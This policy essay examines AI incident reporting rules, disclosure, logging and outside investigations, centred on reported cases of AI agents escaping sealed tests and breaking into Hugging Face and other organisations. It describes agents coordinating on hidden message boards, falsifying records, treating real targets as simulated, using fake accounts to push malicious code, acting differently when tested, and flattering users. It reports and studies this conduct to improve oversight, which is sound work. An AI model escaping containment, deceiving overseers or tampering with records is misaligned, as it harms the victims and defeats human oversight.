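Suppose that a man in a suicidal crisis talks to a chatbot for several hours, the chatbot encourages him, and he is hospitalised. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts both hospitalisation and psychological illness that prevents day-to-day functioning as serious harm to health. But Article 73 would not apply, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. A company that follows the code of practice would have to report the incident within 15 days, or within 10 if the man died and the company reasonably suspected a connection. The three state laws would not require a report even if he died, because one death is not a catastrophe as they define it and nobody lost control of the model. California's 24-hour rule would not change this, because it only shortens the deadline for events that must already be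 reported.

In the second event, the benefits score penalises one district. The Commission's draft limits reports about fundamental rights to large-scale, significant infringements, and one of its examples is a credit score that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. The benefits score is similar enough to that example that the vendor would have to report it within 15 days once Article 73 fully applies, though the state laws would again not require a report.

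The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. Read literally, these definitions exclude the US hospital algorithm, which predicted costs accurately but ranked Black patients too low. A vendor might therefore object that its score worked as designed. The draft's examples of biased hiring and credit systems suggest that such cases do count. The final guidance should state that a system can cause a serious incident even when it works as its developer intended.

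In the third event, an AI agent under test enters another company's computers, reads some files and leaves without lasting damage. The code requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and gives cyberattacks as an example, but a company could argue that a harmless entry is not serious. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may cover some of the agent incidents of 2026. In the US states, loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the agent's developer would have to report this event only if the agent had deceived the developer to get past controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk.

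| Event | Article 73 | Code of practice | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot worsens a crisis, user in hospital | No | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| Benefits score penalises one district | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply to it | No, unless a general-purpose model produces the score | No |
| Agent enters an outside system, no lasting harm | No | Perhaps, within 5 days | Only with deception and a higher catastrophic risk |

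Even a perfect definition has no effect until the company knows about the harm. A vendor that compares districts may find harm it has to report to the authorities, so companies have a reason not to look. The code partly counters this incentive. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

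### The dispute over near misses

Experts disagree about whether reporting laws should cover near misses such as the third event. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts events in which a system almost caused harm, while the EU and the OECD define an incident as an event that has caused harm. SB 53 also mostly requires that harm has occurred, but its clause on deception covers a model that has so far only increased the risk of harm.

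Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that reporting should be mandatory for all incidents, whatever their severity, and for near misses. Minor events can reveal a danger before it does serious damage, and harms that look insignificant individually may be severe in total. Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

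The objection to requiring near-miss reports is that there could be too many, especially if officials have to read each one. Anthropic's search of its stored transcripts raised 9.2 million flags and identified four incidents. If a law had treated every flag as a near miss, one company could have sent its regulator more reports in a single filing than officials could read. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how to distinguish a near miss from an incident, or whether the same failure in many deployments counts once or many times.

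The EU code takes a middle course on near misses. A company must include near-miss data in its report on a serious incident if it has detected a pattern plausibly connected to the incident. This helps investigators, but the authority receives the warning signs only after the harm has occurred.

A better dividing line would be whether a safeguard failed. If an agent tries to leave a sealed test environment and the barrier holds, the company could add the attempt to a monthly count. If the agent gets out, the company would report the case individually, even if it did no damage. Companies would have to write down in advance which safeguards they rely on. Some cases would still be open to dispute, but there should be few enough individual reports for people to read.

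### OpenAI and Hugging Face, from first signs to disclosure

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report several events in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. It described these events in a short article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
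| 8–13 May | An agent in training tries to reach the internet and fails; others begin leaving one another messages on an internal service | OpenAI mentions no alert |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which sees some of the messages and traffic |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who advise that stopping the test is unnecessary |
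| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage of the internal service | Incident responders, who find that someone had gained administrator control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity starts an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
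| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI told the public what had happened within about a day of understanding it, but reached that understanding 55 days after the late-May observation. A team had noticed the agents' messages in May, and on-call staff had identified them on 27 June. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the messages or see their significance, so they treated the outage as a security fault. Engineers repaired the service and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had rebuilt their message board and were back on the internet.

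The delay model has a single moment of detection, which is hard to identify in this case. The on-call staff on 27 June knew which test was responsible and could apparently have stopped it, but they did not know that the same behaviour had been going on for a month. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

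A duty to report failed safeguards might have helped, depending on its deadline. Counting from 27 June, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, eleven days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. A 15-day limit would have allowed until 12 July, after the agents had broken in. An official would still have had to recognize the report's importance and call OpenAI, whose own staff had not recognized the importance of what they had observed. But to write the report, someone would have had to gather the May and June observations in one place.

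Hugging Face's first notice was incomplete. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials while it was still assessing the effects on customers. It published a full reconstruction on 27 July, and later edits corrected the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets. The early notice was still useful. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, at first only as a customer worried about its own data.

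On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, which had also turned up OpenAI's server name. California alleges in its lawsuit that Hugging Face alerted OpenAI, while OpenAI's report begins with its own alert on 19 July. According to OpenAI's more detailed account, each company had part of the evidence, and they saw the connection when they compared it.

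Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. The company promised a technical report without naming a date, and published it 36 days after its first disclosure.

### One disclosure prompts another search

Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it stopped all such tests that day after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither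 had noticed the intrusion.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months and took a day to find it once it knew what to look for. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, whereas a configuration mistake had left Anthropic's models with an open connection. But in both cases models had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed, and Anthropic could check for that without knowing how OpenAI's agents had escaped.

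None of the reporting laws alone would have led to this search, because they require reports to an authority but do not require anyone to warn other developers. The United Airlines pilots' warning in 1974 similarly did not reach other airlines. Under Article 73, national authorities must at least report every serious incident to the European Commission. The Commission or a state agency could then send all developers a short notice within days, describing the type of failure and how to search for it, without naming the company.

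This is a single case, and OpenAI's disclosure was world news. A routine notice from an agency might not lead a company to stop its tests and search 141,006 runs. An authority could therefore ask each developer to confirm that it had searched and to state what the search covered. The coverage matters because Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident in records it had left out.

### What companies publish about their models

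Companies also publish information when nothing has gone wrong. A system card reports a model's tests, known faults and safeguards at release. A risk report argues that the remaining danger, usually of extreme harms such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable. Release notes list what changed in an update.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The drop probably overstates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers introduced new indicators and added companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

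The total score is a poor guide to whether outsiders could detect a harm, because it also counts information that serves other purposes. A company can gain points by describing its training data, which may be important to authors and artists but will not show whether a recent update made a chatbot dangerous. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test of the individual items.

| Published item | What an outsider could do with it | What it could have revealed about the GPT-4o update |
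|---|---|---|
| System card | See which faults the developer tested for | That nobody had tested for sycophancy |
| Risk report | Check the assumptions behind a claim of safety | Little, because such reports deal mostly with extreme harms |
| Dated release note | Compare the model's behaviour before and after a change | The new reward signal based on users' ratings |
| Rates of harmful answers by version | See a rise after an update | The sycophancy itself, if OpenAI had measured it |
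| Incident report | Search other systems for the same fault | What competitors should test for |

A more detailed release note would have been the easiest way to give outsiders a chance of finding the problem. OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. If OpenAI had disclosed that it now also trained the model on thumbs-up ratings, a researcher could have guessed that the chatbot might flatter people and tested for this the same day.

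Release notes and system cards are much less useful for exposing a biased benefits score. Researchers cannot compare the score's behaviour before and after an update unless they can submit claims, so the benefits office would need to publish error rates and successful appeals by district.

The state laws require some publication. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. California and New York impose the same duty. Updates like GPT-4o's may go unreported, because a company may not regard them as substantial until users complain. The duty also applies only when a model is deployed. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so the public had no system card or release note for it. California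 does require large developers to send its emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report with a summary. An audit can show that a company ignored its own safety plan, but is unlikely to reveal a harm that the plan never mentioned, such as sycophancy.

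### Objections to disclosure

Publishing details of an attack can help the next attacker. Companies can reduce this risk by choosing when to publish and how much detail to include. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about one flaw on 6 July, seven weeks before it published the technical report. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and promised to release one with light redactions. Anthropic began its search because it learned that models had reached the internet from a sealed test, and that fact would have been of little use to a criminal.

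Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding some details than others. A competitor could learn from a detailed account of a training method, and even a little from a note about thumbs-up ratings, but very little from the date of an update, the number of incidents or the name of the safeguard that failed. Where secrecy is justified, an authority could receive the full version in confidence. In Illinois, however, the state agency and the attorney general receive the redacted audit report while the developer keeps the complete one, according to Morrison Foerster.

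The most serious objection is that companies write these documents to reassure. OpenAI's article of 26 August mentions the late-May observation but leaves out the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue, which appear only in the technical report. Anthropic's July account described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", which put most of the blame on the test equipment. By September the company thought one of its training decisions had probably contributed to the worst model's behaviour.

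Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI hid the main facts. Anthropic labelled its account provisional and volunteered that one model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Still, both companies had reasons to prefer a mild interpretation. The European Commission says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. California's lawsuit already cites OpenAI's account of when it noticed the attack.

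A company has less room to tell a comforting story when it answers fixed questions than when it writes a free narrative, if the questions are precise. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the Commission's template has fields for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, but does not define them. OpenAI could defend 26 May, 27 June, 5 July or 19 July as the date of detection, and choosing 19 July would make its response look almost immediate. The form should record every date on which someone in the company saw a sign of the problem, whom they told, and what that person decided.

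## Reconstructing what happened: records and outside investigation

A company can report who saw the first signs of a problem, and when, only if it was keeping records at the time. Investigators often arrive months later, when staff have forgotten details and the developer may have retired the model.

### The records an inquiry needs

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the benefits office stopped one woman's payment, and whether the same fault affected anyone else.

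| Record | What the office would store | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The claim data as the model received them, and the score | Check whether the data or the score was wrong |
| Actions | When the payment stopped and which letter went out | Work out what each person lost |
| Model version | A code computed from the contents of the model file | Find the same model and test it again |
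| Settings | The threshold of 80, and any filters or instructions | See whether a change outside the model caused the harm |
| Approvals | Who set the threshold, and who dismissed a warning | Learn why the fault continued after someone noticed it |

These records are much more useful together. If the office had kept the scores but not the threshold, the investigator could not tell whether refusals rose because the model changed or because a manager lowered the threshold to 70.

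For an AI agent, the log should contain every command, the other system's reply, and the time of each. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate those times, and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI managed to retrieve.

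A system's logs rarely record people's decisions. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that stopping the test was unnecessary, and a record of that advice would have been in a message or an incident ticket. Anthropic's models reached the internet in 2026 because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. The transcripts show that the connection was open, but an investigator would need emails or a contract to find out who was supposed to close it.

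### The minimum in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefits scores.

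The Act specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of benefits scores have more freedom to decide what to log, so one may record the model version with every score while another does not.

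Six months is short compared with the time many harms take to emerge. In the invented benefits office, the faulty score ran for 250 days and wrongly stopped 40 payments a day. If the office deleted each record after 182 days, it would have lost the records from the first 68 days, covering 2,720 wrongly stopped payments, by the time it restored its old method. If it had suspended deletion on day 200, when managers learned of the problem, it would have lost only the records from the first 18 days, covering 720 wrongly stopped payments.

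An operator should stop deleting records as soon as it receives a serious warning. It should probably keep records of decisions about money for as long as either side can still make a claim. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to keep what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but that does not help if they delete the original transcripts before anyone recognises the incident.

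### Keeping records and protecting privacy

The EU's GDPR lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose. A possible future investigation is a weak reason to store every chatbot conversation for years. Millions of people would bear the risk of a leak, and very few of their conversations would ever matter to an inquiry. The argument for keeping the record of a benefits decision is stronger, because the file is smaller and the claimant may need it herself.

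One compromise is to analyse conversations while they exist and keep only the totals. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, the model describes each group, and the tool hides any group with too few people. Staff don't have to read users' messages to see that many of them ask for a certain kind of help.

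The minimum group size can hide a rare, serious harm, and no one can reconstruct a particular case from the totals. A company therefore also needs some individual records, with a short default retention period, strict limits on who can read them, and a way to preserve the relevant ones when a user complains.

Records of internal tests raise fewer of these problems. The cybersecurity test transcripts that Anthropic searched in July 2026 came from equipment with no access to customer data, but some contained private information about strangers that the models had copied from systems they broke into.

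### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed the batch that contained a fourth. The company had relied on AI agents for the search so that it could disclose its findings quickly. Staff noticed the missing batch in August while assembling material for METR's independent inquiry, before that inquiry had produced any findings.

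Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, from agents that other agents had started, and from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found no further incident of similar severity.

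Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could tell the victims what its models had done. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, downloaded the email addresses of all the company's users and deleted an account. The organisations Anthropic contacted first had not noticed the intrusions, and without the transcripts they might never have known which data to check or which passwords to change.

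The help came late, as the fourth incident happened in January, and a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have had no record of it by August. According to Anthropic, checking the internet connections before the tests or monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes less serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed later, in October. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about a murder through an online form, and agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considered the real effects minimal. The September result concerned incidents as severe as the break-ins, so these events do not contradict it, but they show how much that condition excluded.

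### From an operational failure to misaligned models

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test equipment. The test instructions had told the models they had no internet access, and the models' written reasoning mostly treated the systems they reached as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic judged the models themselves misaligned, meaning they had harmful tendencies their developer did not want.

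Anthropic identified a tendency toward biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and a tendency toward recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm. The company also conceded that it should not have used the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

Investigators compared how Claude Mythos 5 interpreted the same evidence with and without the context of an incident in which it had uploaded a malicious package. During the incident, the model clearly identified evidence as coming from the real internet in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Investigators then showed each piece of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79% of the pieces. Part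 of this gap arises because nobody had asked the model that question during the incident, and it did not address the question in its reasoning for 27% of its actions. But for 72% it treated the evidence as simulated, which is hard to reconcile with the copies' answers unless the context had biased the model.

#### Asking the model afterwards

Investigators can cut a transcript at any point, insert a question and let the model answer, as if someone had interrupted the test. They used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

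The answers also depended on how investigators asked. When they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of its answers that it had permission to enter the real company's system. When investigators asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless other tests support it.

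#### Rerunning the transcript with different evidence

A model's output is partly random, so the same transcript can continue in different ways. Investigators can change a piece of evidence in the transcript, rerun the model many times from the same point, and count how often it still takes the harmful action.

| Model | What investigators added | Reruns in which the model continued against outside systems |
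|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a real business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
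| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

A mistaken belief that the system was not real does not fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model went on acting at much the same rate when it saw signs that the system was real. With those signs, its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, compared with about 11% without them. The explicit statement that the system was real did stop it from uploading the package by the original route, so its belief probably played some part. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than whether the target was real.

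The reruns also undermined the most encouraging observation in the July account, that an internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When investigators restarted the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It had stopped partly by luck, which investigators could not have learned from the original transcript alone. If every stretch of ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have had an even chance of doing so within about 120 actions. If the stretches were not independent, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

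#### Looking at internal activity

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, one tool produced text indicating that the surroundings were real. This might mean the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's output can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

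The reruns also have limits. They begin after the model has taken questionable steps, which may make it more likely to continue. In longer reruns, another copy of Claude simulates the replies from outside systems. Language models scored most of the results, and staff could not check every score. The differences between versions of a transcript are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Those differences, together with the comparison of evidence, support the change of diagnosis reasonably well. The new diagnosis was also less flattering to Anthropic, so the company is unlikely to have changed it to protect its reputation.

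#### The search for a cause

None of these methods established why Mythos 5 reasoned this way. Anthropic already suspected that its decision to leave out training tasks that teach a model to accept failure had contributed. To test a similar idea, it took a checkpoint saved midway through Mythos 5's training and trained another version from there, using a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate boundaries. That version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This small comparison suggests that more such training would have helped, but it does not show where the problem began.

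Newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models took such actions only when they described their surroundings as simulated in their reasoning. Because the surroundings were in fact simulated, the test cannot show how these models would behave on the real internet.

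Outsiders could examine the same question after a separate incident. In 9 of 43 test runs at UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. If Anthropic had investigated alone, readers might have taken its explanation as settled.

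### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was an early trial of outside access. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August 2026. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen with a simpler search for agents that used the main message board, bringing the total to about 1,300 after overlaps. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other investigators could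 use the same check when the organisation under investigation selects the records.

With this material, Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An operator should therefore store its records where the system under investigation cannot reach or change them.

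#### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

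The security alert of 27 June falls within those dates, but the questions don't cover the staff's decision to let the test continue, the kind of decision an air accident board would normally examine. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but must rely on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

The investigators also could not question or rerun the internal research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it prevented the kind of experiments that changed Anthropic's diagnosis. OpenAI could have kept the model out of ordinary use and still run a copy for the investigators on an isolated machine.

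#### Relying on AI to read the transcripts

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third summarised a malicious action without making clear that the action was deceptive.

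GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them about the attack, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. A competitor's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to share confidential transcripts with it. An open-weights model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, but its analysis might have been less capable.

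#### Redactions and future invitations

OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, though it had agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and main terms of their work. For intellectual property reasons, it let them quote the agents' reasoning only 30 times, while their private report contained over 100 such extracts. They paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators state that, apart from these extracts and any removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

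METR took no payment, but its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they acknowledged that this concern had affected their judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy than silence would have, but readers still cannot tell which passages the concern softened. Even an unpaid investigator will face this pressure if they need the company's permission to return.

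### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies announced longer arrangements in which outside experts work inside the company. They had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic's arrangement with METR covers six people, who also have company computers and office space. The company is developing three levels of access, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, which the biosecurity group SecureBio has, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

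OpenAI chose four organisations for separate tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

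Apollo's terms allow a fairly direct comparison with METR's. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives most of the details.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that is infeasible or unsafe to share, or that is intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
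| Talking to employees | Employees may share information, with certain exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publishing conclusions | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo can publish independent conclusions |
| Publishing evidence | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can limit the evidence, but Apollo can explain the limits of its work |

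METR has the broader access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

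These restrictions matter most for finding out who approved what. Internal messages are a likely place to find an engineer's early warning or a manager's reason for ignoring it. An employee who knows about either may also hesitate to speak if OpenAI has to join the conversation first.

#### What the first reports revealed

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how publication rights work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, though the published review contains no evidence that it did.

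In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

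Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can see that METR reached its own view, but they have to trust its reasons. Where the redacted evidence is a trade secret, a second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

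METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic break-ins by early December 2026. Anthropic announced the investigation in September for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the November work on AI research was separate from this investigation. METR's agreement on the break-ins covers transcripts from outside the incident period, so it can look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI had excluded from its inquiry.

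Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own assessors, which experts quoted by CNA see as a threat to independence. The assessments also cover a narrow range of subjects. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so its staff can study an agent's attack in a test but cannot read a conversation in which Claude encouraged a user to harm himself. They could partly investigate such harm with a tool like Clio if they could choose the questions and test its classifications on conversations from consenting users.

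## Who can order a system changed or withdrawn

METR can publish what it learns about Anthropic's models, but it can't make the company change or withdraw one. Journalists and ombudsmen also rely on others to act on their findings, and those others often have reasons not to.

The operator usually pays for a withdrawal, while other people suffer the harm. If the benefits office suspends its fraud score, it must pay caseworkers to assess claims by hand, and avoiding wrongful refusals saves it no money. The operator can also dispute the evidence, as Merck did with its first rofecoxib trial and Epic did with the test of its sepsis model. When several bodies share responsibility, each can rely on another, as the Ombudsman and the departments did over Robodebt.

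A company can correct a system voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o, or under threat, such as the one New York's regulators made to UnitedHealth over the hospital algorithm. An authority can also order the correction, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a correction was voluntary, because a company that expects an order can act first and call its decision voluntary.

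### Powers under the EU's AI Act

| Provision | Who must or can act | Condition | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | December 2027 for uses such as benefits, August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | Reason to suspect a risk, then a finding that the system breaches the Act | August 2026 |
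| Article 93 | European Commission, for general-purpose models | "Necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, also a serious concern after an evaluation | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The provider, here the vendor of a benefits score, has the first duty to act. The text in the European Commission's *Article 20* requires a vendor with reason to think its score breaches the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Withdrawal stops the vendor from supplying the score to new customers, while a recall also takes it out of use in offices that already have it. The vendor must tell those offices what it has done. If the score endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. These duties do not yet apply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. When they do, the vendor will still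 be the first to judge whether its own product breaches the Act.

A national authority can step in under Article 79. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. The authority evaluates a system if it has "sufficient reason" to think that the system presents a risk.
2. If it finds a breach of the Act, it requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.
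3. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country, or withdraw or recall it.
4. The ban counts as justified if no other member state and not the Commission objects within three months.

The faulty score would wrongly stop another 840 payments over fifteen working days, or about three weeks. The evaluation before that period has no deadline and could take much longer.

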